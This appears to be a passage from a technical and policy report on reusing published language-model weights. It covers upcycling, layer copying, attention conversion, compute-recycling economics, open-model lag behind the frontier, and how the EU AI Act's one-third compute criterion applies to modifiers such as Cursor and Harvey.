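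### Adding layers by copying

A developer can also enlarge a model, usually to give it room to learn more than the original could. The simplest way is to copy layers. The South Korean company Upstage did this to turn the 32-layer Mistral 7B into a 48-layer model with 10.7 billion weights (Kim, Park and colleagues, *SOLAR 10.7B*, 2023). Upstage made two copies of the model, removed the last 8 layers from the first and the first 8 from the second, and joined them end to end.

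The cuts make the join smoother. Two full copies would feed the output of layer 32, which is nearly ready to be turned into a predicted token, into layer 1, which was trained to process raw text. With the cuts, layer 24 feeds layer 9 instead. Performance still dropped at first, but it recovered quickly with continued pretraining. SOLAR averaged 66.0 on six tests, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B.

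Part of that gain may come from the extra training rather than the extra layers. To separate the two effects, a developer has to train the unexpanded model on the same text too. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) includes this control.

Two other ways of adding layers disturb the model less. LLaMA Pro inserts copied layers whose final output weights are all zero. Each layer in these networks adds its output to its input, so a layer that outputs zero changes nothing, and the enlarged model at first produces exactly the same output as the original. Only the new layers are then trained. The second way is to duplicate middle layers that barely change their input. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that a model enlarged this way scored about as well as the 8-billion-weight original before any further training.

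### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

Sparse upcycling turns a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, into a mixture of experts like K2. Each layer of a dense model has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own. The developer copies the feed-forward block to make, say, eight experts and keeps everything else. The only new part is the router, which assigns tokens to experts and starts with random weights.

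The random router does no harm at first because the experts are identical. If it sends a token to two of them and mixes their outputs in proportions of 0.7 and 0.3, the result equals the original block's output. As training proceeds, the router sends different tokens to different experts, which gradually specialise, while a small penalty keeps it from overusing a few of them. Several groups have tried to speed this up by adding random noise to the copies, without success.

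In *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Liew, Kato and Takase (2025) measured when upcycling is worthwhile. They trained dense models with 15 million to 1 billion weights, upcycled them after different amounts of training, and compared the results with mixtures of the same design trained from scratch. The largest upcycled model, with eight experts, two of them active, had 6.8 billion weights and needed more than six times the memory of the dense original, but only 1.75 times the compute per token.

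For this design, they fitted the following relation:

upcycled loss = 16.3 × P^−0.043 × S^(−0.085 + 0.0008 × ln P) + 8.53 × N^−0.112 + 0.165

P is the number of tokens in the dense stage, S the number after upcycling and N the number of weights in the dense model. As in Liew and Kato's other study, a longer first stage gives a better start but slower progress afterwards. Liew and colleagues suspect that copies of a well-trained block are already so good that training has little reason to make them differ. They have no theory that predicts the effect. Training from scratch on D tokens follows another curve:

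from-scratch loss = 32.0 × D^−0.161 + 7.05 × N^−0.080 + 0.165

They looked for the point where the two routes perform equally well when the dense and upcycling stages are equally long. For a dense model with a billion weights, that point is about 4 billion tokens per stage. A mixture trained from scratch on 4 billion tokens then matches one trained on 4 billion as a dense model and another 4 billion after upcycling. With longer stages, the mixture trained from scratch performs better with half as many tokens. Their formula puts the point at only about 1.2 billion tokens for a 7-billion-weight model, though they tested nothing that large.

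That threshold matters to someone who has to train both stages. Someone who downloads the dense model gets the first stage free, often a very long one, and should compare the new tokens alone. Take the study's own billion-weight model, which had 74 billion tokens of dense training. The two equations give:

| Tokens of upcycling | Tokens from scratch for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 5 billion | 9 billion |
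| 37 billion | 37 billion |
| 100 billion | 78 billion |

Upcycling a published model and training from scratch both train the same network, so each token takes the same compute, about 1.05 × 10^10 FLOP. Upcycling with 5 billion tokens saves about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, but the saving falls to zero at about 37 billion. At 100 billion, starting from the published model would waste about 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP. An error of 0.015 in the predicted loss, about what Liew and colleagues report for extrapolation, could move the break-even point to anywhere from 23 to 70 billion tokens.

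Upcycling keeps its advantage over training from scratch for longer when the starting model is better trained. For a dense model trained on a trillion tokens, the same equations predict that 100 billion tokens of upcycling would match 160 billion tokens of training from scratch. This is far beyond the range of the data used to fit the equations, so it only suggests that upcycling the models available for download today may be more worthwhile than the study's headline threshold implies.

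Earlier studies disagreed on how many tokens a model trained from scratch needs to catch up with an upcycled one. Komatsuzaki and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2022, found that it needed about 120% of the tokens used in the dense stage, while Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2024 that it needed less than 100%. Liew and colleagues attribute the difference to model size and the length of the dense stage. They also found that a developer without a dense model should never train one just to upcycle it.

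### Replacing the attention mechanism

Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the model must store data for the entire text. Linear attention replaces this growing store with a summary of fixed size, which saves memory and time on long documents. Most conversions leave a few standard attention layers in place. If a model keeps 8 of its 32, the growing store shrinks to a quarter of its original size, and the converted layers add only their small fixed summaries.

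*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes the usual two-stage procedure. The developer first trains each new layer to reproduce the output of the layer it replaces, then trains the whole model to match the original's predictions. In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025), these stages use only 100 million and 600 million tokens of text. For a model with 8 billion weights, running both stages once takes at most about 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP, including the compute to run the original model. That is less than two days on one A100 at peak speed. The developer has to repeat the stages, because this method involves converting every layer before determining which ones should keep standard attention.

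Most of the work goes into parts the original model doesn't have. For example, a common type of linear attention needs settings for how quickly its summary of earlier tokens fades and how much each new token adds to it, and copying the old weights doesn't supply them. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) estimates these settings from the original's attention patterns before training begins. Across four teacher models, this cut the tokens needed to reach a given level of recovery by a factor of 4.9 to 9.2 compared with copying the weights alone.

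The quality lost can be large when no standard attention remains. *Degrees of Freedom for Linear Attention* (2025) converted GPT-2, OpenAI's small model from 2019, and even the best conversion raised the loss from 3.36 to 3.97. The converted model typically gave the correct next token little more than half the probability the original did. A modern model that keeps some standard layers should lose less. It will probably be weakest at exact recall from long documents, because a fixed-size summary can't hold every detail, and benchmarks that use short texts won't reveal that.

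### Deciding whether to alter a model at all

Before pruning, a developer should look for a published model that is already the right size. Ministral 3's pruned 14B base model beats the Qwen3 model of that size on factual questions and mathematics but trails it slightly on three broader tests, and anyone can download Qwen3 and avoid the cost of pruning. Pruning makes more sense when no suitable model exists, as with the game character's 4-gigabyte limit, or when the larger model has a skill that its smaller rivals lack. It is most valuable to companies such as NVIDIA and Mistral, because they already have a strong large model and the data to distil it, and can add smaller models to their range for a fraction of the usual cost.

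Enlarging a model is harder to justify now that large open-weight models are common. Layer copying suits a developer with a strong small model in an under-served language and plenty of new text. If layer copying isn't working, the enlarged model will do no better than the original trained further with the same compute. Upcycling suits a short training run. When it fails, the loss starts well below that of a model trained from scratch but flattens early. A few small runs can reveal this before the large one begins.

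Converting a model's attention is cheap enough that cost rarely prevents a developer from trying it. A developer who works with long documents can convert a model, insert facts at different points in those documents, and check whether the converted model still finds them.

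## Judging whether reuse can bring a developer to the frontier

A developer who retrains or reshapes a published model starts from where its publisher stopped. To match the best closed models, the developer still has to close the remaining gap while the leading companies keep training larger models. How much reuse helps depends mostly on how the developer's own compute budget compares with the compute used to train the published model.

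### Why earlier training adds little to the largest runs

Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023), by Matthew Barnett, makes the main argument that leaders gain little from reuse. Barnett, who later ran the transfer experiments on Pythia, asked how much a developer would gain if everything spent on its earlier models carried over into the newest one without loss.

Suppose a developer trains one model a year, and its budget in FLOP grows by a factor r each year. If this year's run uses C, last year's used C/r, the one before used C/r², and so on. Together they come to:

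C × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + …)

Call the sum in the bracket S. Dividing every term by r gives the same series without its leading 1, so S/r = S − 1. Solving for S gives:

S = r / (r − 1)

Barnett put the growth of training compute at 4.2-fold a year, which makes S about 1.3. Even with perfect reuse of every earlier model, the developer would do only as well as someone who trained from scratch with a budget about 30% larger. Three-quarters of that gain comes from last year's model alone. He repeated the sum for other growth rates:

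| What grows | Growth per year | Most that reuse can multiply the latest run by |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2× | 1.3× |
| Training compute and algorithms | 10.5× | 1.1× |
| Chips only, with constant spending | 1.3× | 4.1× |
| Chips and algorithms, with constant spending | 3.3× | 1.4× |

Compute for leading language models has more recently grown about fivefold a year, which lowers the limit to 1.25. At that pace, compute grows by a quarter in about seven weeks, so perfect reuse gives a leader no more than seven weeks of ordinary growth would. The third row shows that if companies stopped increasing their spending each year and only their chips improved, old models would be worth several times as much to them.

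The limit also depends on the assumption of one run a year. If compute budgets grow fivefold a year but a developer trains a new model every six months, the budget grows only 2.2-fold between runs, and the limit rises to 1.8. Moonshot's K2.5, for example, came about six months after K2 and, by Epoch AI's estimates, used roughly twice as much total training compute, so about half of that total came from K2. Barnett's argument is stronger for a leader's large jumps in scale than for the updates it releases in between.

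### Two ways to recycle a model

Barnett distinguished two kinds of reuse. Kickstarting is a form of distillation in which a new model learns from an older model's outputs for at least part of its training. In model augmentation, the developer keeps the old weights and trains them further, perhaps after changing or enlarging the network.

Kickstarting leaves the developer free to choose a new design, but the new model has to relearn what the old one knew. Barnett represented the loss with a number α between 0 and 1:

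value of this model = its own compute + α × value of the previous model

A model's value is the compute needed to match its performance by training from scratch. After many rounds of reuse, this value approaches r / (r − α) times the latest run's compute. In 2018 experiments that Barnett cites, kickstarting brought a new model to a baseline level in as few as 10% of the usual training steps. If that implies α = 0.9, and compute grows 4.2-fold (r = 4.2), the model's value is about 1.27 times the latest run's compute, close to the limit for perfect reuse.

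Augmentation avoids the relearning but keeps the old design, which may learn more slowly than newer ones. Above a certain scale, for example, the attention layers in current language models suit text better than convolutional layers, an older design best known from image recognition. Someone who kept adding to a convolutional language model would also have kept its weaknesses. Barnett assumed that recycled weights let a developer use only a fraction β of the progress in algorithms. If compute and algorithms together improve by a factor q between models, his equations lead to this long-run comparison with training from scratch:

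value of recycled model / value of new model = β × q / (q − 1)

When q is 10.5, augmentation is better than starting from scratch only if β is above about 0.90. If β is 0.8, the developer that augments ends up with the equivalent of 12% less compute than if it had started from scratch.

Barnett had no measurement of β, and his report contains no training experiments. The penalty may be smaller than he feared, since developers can also apply better data and RL to old weights, and can now convert a trained model's attention layers with very little compute. The size of the network is harder to change. Barnett also warned that his calculations leave out any help that models give to AI research. If a slightly better model helped its developer find better algorithms sooner, reuse would be worth more than its share of the FLOP.

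### The same sum for a small developer

Leaders gain little because their earlier runs are small compared with their next one. A small developer who downloads a model is in the opposite position. Barnett didn't work out that case, but his sum extends to it easily. If the starting model is worth B and the developer's own budget is b, full reuse multiplies the budget by:

(B + b) / b = 1 + B/b

| Developer's own budget | Total with full reuse | Budget multiplied by |
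|---|---|---|
| B/100 | 1.01B | 101 |
| B/10 | 1.1B | 11 |
| B | 2B | 2 |
| 5B | 6B | 1.2 |
| 50B | 51B | 1.02 |

Harvey's budget for Tenet belongs near the top of the table. Cursor's budget for Composer 2.5 was almost six times the starting model's compute, so it belongs near the bottom. Both companies could download their starting models, but Harvey gained far more from reuse relative to its budget.

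Reuse can multiply a small developer's compute without bringing it to the frontier. A developer that adds a tenth of B to the published model ends up with 1.1B in total, so its model may be much better at one job but can be only slightly better overall than the one anyone can download. Suppose a leading company uses 10B of its own compute. Without reuse, it has 100 times as much as the small developer. If both reuse the same published model, the leader has 11B and the small developer has 1.1B, so the leader still has ten times as much.

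The difference in performance can be much smaller than the difference in compute suggests, because published weights also reflect their publisher's better methods. Epoch estimates GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11 times K2.5's, though it labels the estimate speculative. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, K2.5 reached 148.2 and GPT-5 reached 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Moonshot reached that score less than six months after GPT-5's release, but by then OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 153.7.

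### Why the FLOP may not add up

Adding b to B assumes that two stages of training are worth as much as a single run with the same total. But part of B is worth little to a specialist. A law firm, for example, gains hardly anything from the compute Moonshot spent on chemistry or French. Liew and Kato also found that longer pretraining made later tokens less useful, which suggests that two stages are worth less than a single run with the same total, at least for continued pretraining with a lot of data.

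The size of a published model limits what extra compute can achieve. For a given budget, a developer training from scratch can choose the best balance between weights and tokens, but someone who continues training a published model can add only tokens. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, reports that recent open-weight models were trained on 20 times more data per weight than a well-known 2022 study found best. Publishers do this to make models cheaper to run. As a result, training such a model on more tokens will improve it less than the same compute would improve a larger one.

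RL makes the sum even harder to interpret. Much of its compute goes into generating attempts, including many that teach the model nothing, so RL may use more FLOP than pretraining for each thing the model learns. But RL can teach a model to finish a long programming task, an ability that further pretraining on plain text might hardly improve. No fixed conversion rate between pretraining FLOP and RL FLOP would fit both cases.

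The sum can also understate the benefit of reuse. RL on programming tasks can't start from random weights, because a model that produces gibberish never earns a reward. Without a published model, a developer with a budget of 3B would have to spend perhaps B on pretraining first, leaving 2B for RL. If it downloads the weights, it can spend all 3B on RL. That is an increase of half, while the formula above gives a third. The multipliers are good enough to show that small developers gain far more than large ones, but not to predict how well a particular model will perform.

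### How far behind published models are

Measurements of finished models avoid some of this uncertainty. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the open model with the highest ECI score and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To allow for error, it recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. The average gap rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher. The average gap in ECI score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

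Other measurements cover particular skills or later models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch index of cyber skills. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a public closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

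| What was compared | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Best on each day | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Fitted trend | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | Open-weight models generally | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
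| General ability, on release | Kimi K3 | 95 days | Raschka |
| General ability, on release | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Raschka |

It is hard to tell from these figures whether open models are catching up. The gap has narrowed on AISI's tests, where it was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But it has widened slightly on Epoch's measure of general ability, where it averaged three months from 2023 to October 2025.

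Raschka's figures are low partly because he measures the gap on the day the weights are released, when it is smallest. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, since no open model had overtaken it. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368, against K3.1 Pro's 337. The best American starting model, Amazon's Ergo, was further behind, at 175 days on its release.

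Estimates of K3's lag vary more than Raschka's precise count suggests. Before Moonshot released the weights, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind, with six as his best guess. He expected K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, and thought its pretraining lagged further than its post-training. If he is right about the pretraining, a developer who replaces only the post-training keeps the part that is further behind.

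The gap is wide in offensive cyber skills. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 on ExploitBench, which has models try to turn known vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%, and that K3 fell well short and failed at the hardest levels. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2.

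Most of these figures probably understate how far open models trail the frontier. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores, and leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into seven or eight. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because they often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them in a degraded form.

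Small developers may not be able to use the model that sets the record. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 below, a gap of more than four months. Adapting a model also takes time. If a company had started from K3 on the day its weights came out and trained for two months, as Harvey did for Tenet, it would have finished about five months behind the frontier in any skill the training didn't improve.

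Barnett's growth rates allow a rough estimate of the compute needed to close the gap. If compute and algorithms together improve 10.5-fold a year, the frontier advances by a factor of 2.2 in four months and 3.2 in six. A developer starting from a model four to six months behind the frontier would then have to add 1.2 to 2.2 times that model's effective compute just to match the frontier as it stood when the developer started. A developer with a tenth of B therefore could not close the gap across all skills.

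Reaching the frontier in a single field takes less compute. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that the model matched those two closed models on programming benchmarks such as SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor had several times B in compute and used nearly all of it on programming.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Published weights are one of several reasons why a given level of performance gets cheaper over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, examined two others, cheaper chips and better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Their model has two steps. Chip prices determine how many FLOP an investment buys, and algorithms determine what performance those FLOP produce:

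performance = algorithms(chips(investment))

As both improve, more developers can afford any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Every developer, including those already ahead, also gets more from the same investment, which they call the performance effect. A company that spends $1 billion therefore reaches new abilities before one that spends $1 million, and has made further progress by the time the smaller spender reaches them. The gap can widen, because the largest companies have raised their spending faster than everyone else.

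This lead matters more in some markets than in others. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a more accurate one is worth almost nothing and followers can catch up. But where models compete directly, as in trading or law, Pilz and colleagues expect even a small lead to bring outsized rewards. A law firm might pay for the best closed model in a dispute with a rival and use an adapted open model to sort its files.

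Published weights fit the access half of this model well, though they widen access faster than falling prices do. A small developer gets the publisher's level of performance on the day of release, instead of waiting years for training to become affordable. In the notation above, its compute becomes B plus whatever its own investment buys. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who release their weights let others bypass the investment barrier, and that nobody can reverse such a release.

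The performance effect describes reuse less well. A new algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result helps a leader as much as doubling its compute. Published weights add the same B to everyone's compute, which is a much larger proportional increase for a small developer than for a leader. They therefore narrow the relative gap in compute, which cheaper chips and better algorithms leave unchanged. But small developers gain only as much as someone chooses to publish. If the best open-weight developers stopped releasing their models, the access effect would shrink to what cheaper training provides.

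Pilz and colleagues' main conclusion still holds for new abilities. A developer can't download an ability that no published model has, and the companies with the most compute are the most likely to discover it. But in a narrow field, a specialist with data that those companies lack could discover one first.

### Cursor's next model

Cursor is a useful test of these arguments because it first adapted another company's weights and later gained access to a cluster with the computing power of a million H100s. In May 2026, its post introducing Composer 2.5 also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, using ten times more total compute. In June, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* then reported that Cursor was training the model with 10 to 20 times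 the compute of its earlier models, and that it would be about as large as Claude Opus and the GPT models.

Barnett's calculation suggests that this was sensible. Cursor says that K2.5 accounted for about 15% of Composer 2.5's total compute. If the new model used ten times as much compute as Composer 2.5, starting from K2.5 again would have added at most 1.5% to it, and starting from Composer 2.5 would have added at most 10%. Either choice would have tied Cursor to K2.5's size and design, or forced it to enlarge a trillion-weight network, which no published experiment has shown to be worthwhile at that scale.

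The from-scratch model was probably Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI launched on 8 July 2026. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026), Cursor called it "our most powerful model yet" and the first it had built for more than software engineering. The date and broader purpose match what Cursor had said in June, but neither company identified it in its launch statement as the model announced in May. SpaceXAI trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, calling it "an Opus-class model". That would put it near the frontier, but Musk has an interest in rating his own company's model highly.

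One company's decision can't settle the question, especially as Cursor had other reasons to stop using Moonshot's weights. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) mentions the backlash over Composer 2's starting model and suggests that an American company's reliance on a Chinese model could raise concerns. A developer that owns all of its weights also doesn't have to follow anyone else's licence. Cursor hasn't published a comparison of the two approaches, so outsiders can't tell how much extra compute, if any, it needed to start again.

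Cursor started again with new weights, but it planned to use both companies' data and training techniques. It could also reuse the programming tasks, automatic tests and simulated coding sessions it had built for Composer to train the new network.

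## Counting compute under the law when the starting model is someone else's

Suppose a company downloads Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and trains it further with another 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced, and places extra duties on its provider. If only the company's own compute counts, the new model is at half the threshold. If Moonshot's compute counts as well, the total is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. The two counts differ only when a company builds on someone else's model.

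The EU has the most detailed answer. California and New York use a higher threshold, 10^26, and their laws leave more to interpretation.

### The one-third criterion

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, which is roughly whoever develops one and offers it in the EU under its own name. The Act's preamble states that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the person doing it becomes a provider. The European Commission gave conditions for this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, issued on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

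The guidelines define a downstream modifier as someone who changes another provider's model without working on that provider's behalf. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change is significant for the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Because that is hard to check, the Commission adds an indicative criterion, under which the modifier counts as a provider if the compute used for the modification is more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

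Cursor reports its compute as a share of the total, so the criterion needs converting. If the original took B and the modification takes exactly B/3, the modifier's share of the finished model is:

(B/3) / (B + B/3) = (1/3) / (4/3) = 1/4

One third of the original is therefore one quarter of the total.

The Commission chose a relative test because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Training K2.5 on 100 billion new tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, while training a model with 3.7 billion weights on them takes 2.2 × 10^21. The first developer would therefore reach a fixed limit after training on much less data than the second. The Commission also reasons that a modification above the one-third threshold probably uses enough new data to raise copyright questions, and that the original provider couldn't have foreseen its effect on the model's risks. It expected few modifications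 to qualify in 2025 and called the criterion mainly forward-looking, eight months before Cursor released Composer 2.

The criterion doesn't apply to a company that keeps training its own model. As the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, the final guidelines treat everything the original provider does after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses.

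### When nobody has published the original figure

A modifier can apply the criterion only if it knows how much compute the original model took, and the Act doesn't guarantee it that information. In its published FAQ, the European Commission lists computational resources in the documentation that providers must keep for the authorities, but not in the information they must give to companies building on their models. Providers of genuinely open-source models without systemic risk don't have to produce either document. A modifier will often have to estimate the figure from the model's size and the number of tokens it was trained on.

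If it can't do that either, the guidelines replace "a third of the original" with a fixed amount:

| Original model | Limit for the modification | In FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | A third of 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Any other general-purpose model | A third of 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

Systemic risk is the EU's term for large-scale harm, such as harm to public health or security, that is specific to the most advanced models. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it exceeds the lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, and can generate language, or images or video from text.

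Each substitute is a third of the minimum compute that usually places a model in that category, so a modifier who lacks the real figure will usually face a lower limit than one who has it. For K2.5, a third of the estimated compute is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 60 times the substitute.

### Which operations count

The guidelines contain two definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, or when working out whether a model has it, the developer must use a broader cumulative count. As a general rule, this includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives these examples:

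| Included in the cumulative count | Not required in the cumulative count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the weights | Evaluations and red-teaming that don't improve the model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later discarded | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the model starts from or absorbs | Exploratory research and failed experiments from which only people learn |
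| | Training the parent model used for distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The guidelines don't mention the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. These closely resemble synthetic data, since the model generates them, a scorer sorts them and the model then trains on them. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. By the same reasoning, the cumulative count should include the compute for every attempt, even discarded ones.

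The narrower definition is harder to apply. The model must generate an attempt before it can learn from it, but generating the attempt doesn't change any weights. By the usual rule, leaving out generation reduces the total compute by a quarter. The reduction is larger if the developer discards many attempts, and about a third if the developer uses LoRA.

It is also unclear whether to count the compute used to run the model that scores the attempts. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model but doesn't mention the compute used to run one. Under the general rule, that compute seems to belong in the cumulative count. For Tenet, judging long legal documents may have taken a noticeable amount.

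Developers can estimate the total from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × average share of peak reached

They can also calculate it from the model's design, which for a dense language model gives 6 FLOP per weight per token. Either way, they should believe their estimate is accurate to within 30%, and they have to record their assumptions. Operations count equally whether they use 4-bit or 16-bit numbers.

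### What a modifier has to do

A modifier below the threshold has no duties as a model provider. It may still have duties as the provider of an AI system that contains the model, and those duties don't depend on training compute.

Anyone whose modification exceeds the threshold must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but only for the modification itself. Cursor, for instance, would have to describe the code and programming tasks it used, but not the trillions of tokens Moonshot chose. A company based outside the EU must normally also appoint a representative there.

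The duties are much heavier if the modified model has systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, including with adversarial methods, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A modified model can end up in this category in two ways:

- The original already has systemic risk, and the modifier uses more than a third of its compute. The Commission then presumes that the new model has systemic risk too.
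- The original was below 10^25 FLOP, but the combined compute is above it. Because the cumulative count includes the compute behind any weights a model starts from, the modifier can't leave out the original developer's share.

The guidelines limit the documentation duties to the modification but set no similar limit on the systemic-risk duties. Such a limit seems unworkable, since a company can't assess the risks of its changes without testing the whole model.

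The EU uses a relative count to decide whether the modifier is responsible, and a cumulative count to help decide how extensive its duties are. A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument, and the Commission won't accept safety measures as a reason to lift the classification.

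### Composer 2 and Tenet under the European test

The one-third criterion clearly separates the examples from earlier sections:

| Model | Modifier's compute as a share of the original's | As a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese model based on Qwen3 | About 0.1% | About 0.1% |
| Tenet | 0.2% to 5% | 0.2% to 5% |
| *The EU's line* | *33%* | *25%* |
| Composer 2 | 300% | 75% |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | 85% |

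Cursor's reported compute for Composer 2 is nine times the line, so even large errors in the figure wouldn't change the answer. Suppose the 75% measures chip time, generating attempts doesn't count, and Cursor divided its chip time between training and generation as Prime Intellect did. The training part would still equal 80% of K2.5's compute, which is above the line. Composer 2 would fall below the line only if about eight-ninths of Cursor's reported compute didn't count, for example because most of it went into failed experiments.

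The total is also high enough to trigger the heavier duties. Adding Cursor's estimated 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to K2.5's 6 × 10^24 gives 2.4 × 10^25 for Composer 2. The same calculation for Composer 2.5 gives about 3.9 × 10^25. On these estimates, Cursor is the provider of two models presumed to have systemic risk, even though K2.5 was below the threshold.

Several facts could change that conclusion. The duties apply only if the models are general-purpose and Cursor offers them in the EU, though including them in a product available there is enough. The Commission treats code as text, but it excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. Cursor trained Composer for software work and published scores only for programming, but a model built on K2.5 has probably kept many of its other abilities.

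Cursor could also argue that Composer 2 isn't among the most advanced models, since it scored below GPT-5.4 on Cursor's own benchmark. That argument is weaker for Composer 2.5, which matched two leading closed models on programming tests.

Tenet is probably far below the one-third threshold. A third of K3's pretraining compute is between 3.2 × 10^24 and 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on how many tokens Moonshot used. The highest estimate for Tenet, 5.2 × 10^23, is less than a sixth of the lower figure. Including K3's own RL would raise the threshold. Harvey's use of LoRA makes no difference in itself, because the criterion depends on the compute used, not on how many weights changed.

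The answer for Tenet could change if Harvey had no way to estimate K3's compute, because the limit would then depend on whether K3 has systemic risk. It probably does, since estimates of its pretraining compute range from just under 10^25 FLOP to more than twice that, not counting any RL. In that case the substitute limit is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Tenet is still well below it.

If K3 doesn't have systemic risk, the substitute threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^22. Both estimates of Tenet's compute from chip time are above that, but the estimate from the number of attempts is below it. It would be odd to make Harvey a provider for exceeding this threshold, since every plausible figure for K3's compute puts Tenet's share at 5% or less. A sensible regulator would accept the range of figures for K3 as an estimate, even though it is wider than the 30% margin.

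The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could find that a model below the threshold has changed significantly. This seems unlikely for Tenet, given its modest gains in one field. In its published answers, the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and that it wants to spare most companies that build on existing models.

### What changed in Europe in 2026

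The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus law. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists changes including later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent, but none about modified models. The law firm gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models. These are probably mistakes rather than signs of a new edition, since the criteria it describes are the same as in the 2025 text.

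The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP may change before the one-third criterion does. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes, second-hand, an internal Commission note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on other criteria for systemic risk.

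If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, both Composer models would be below it. Cursor would remain a provider under the one-third criterion, but the automatic presumption of systemic risk would not apply. The larger of the two substitutes would also rise tenfold, because the guidelines define it as a third of the threshold.

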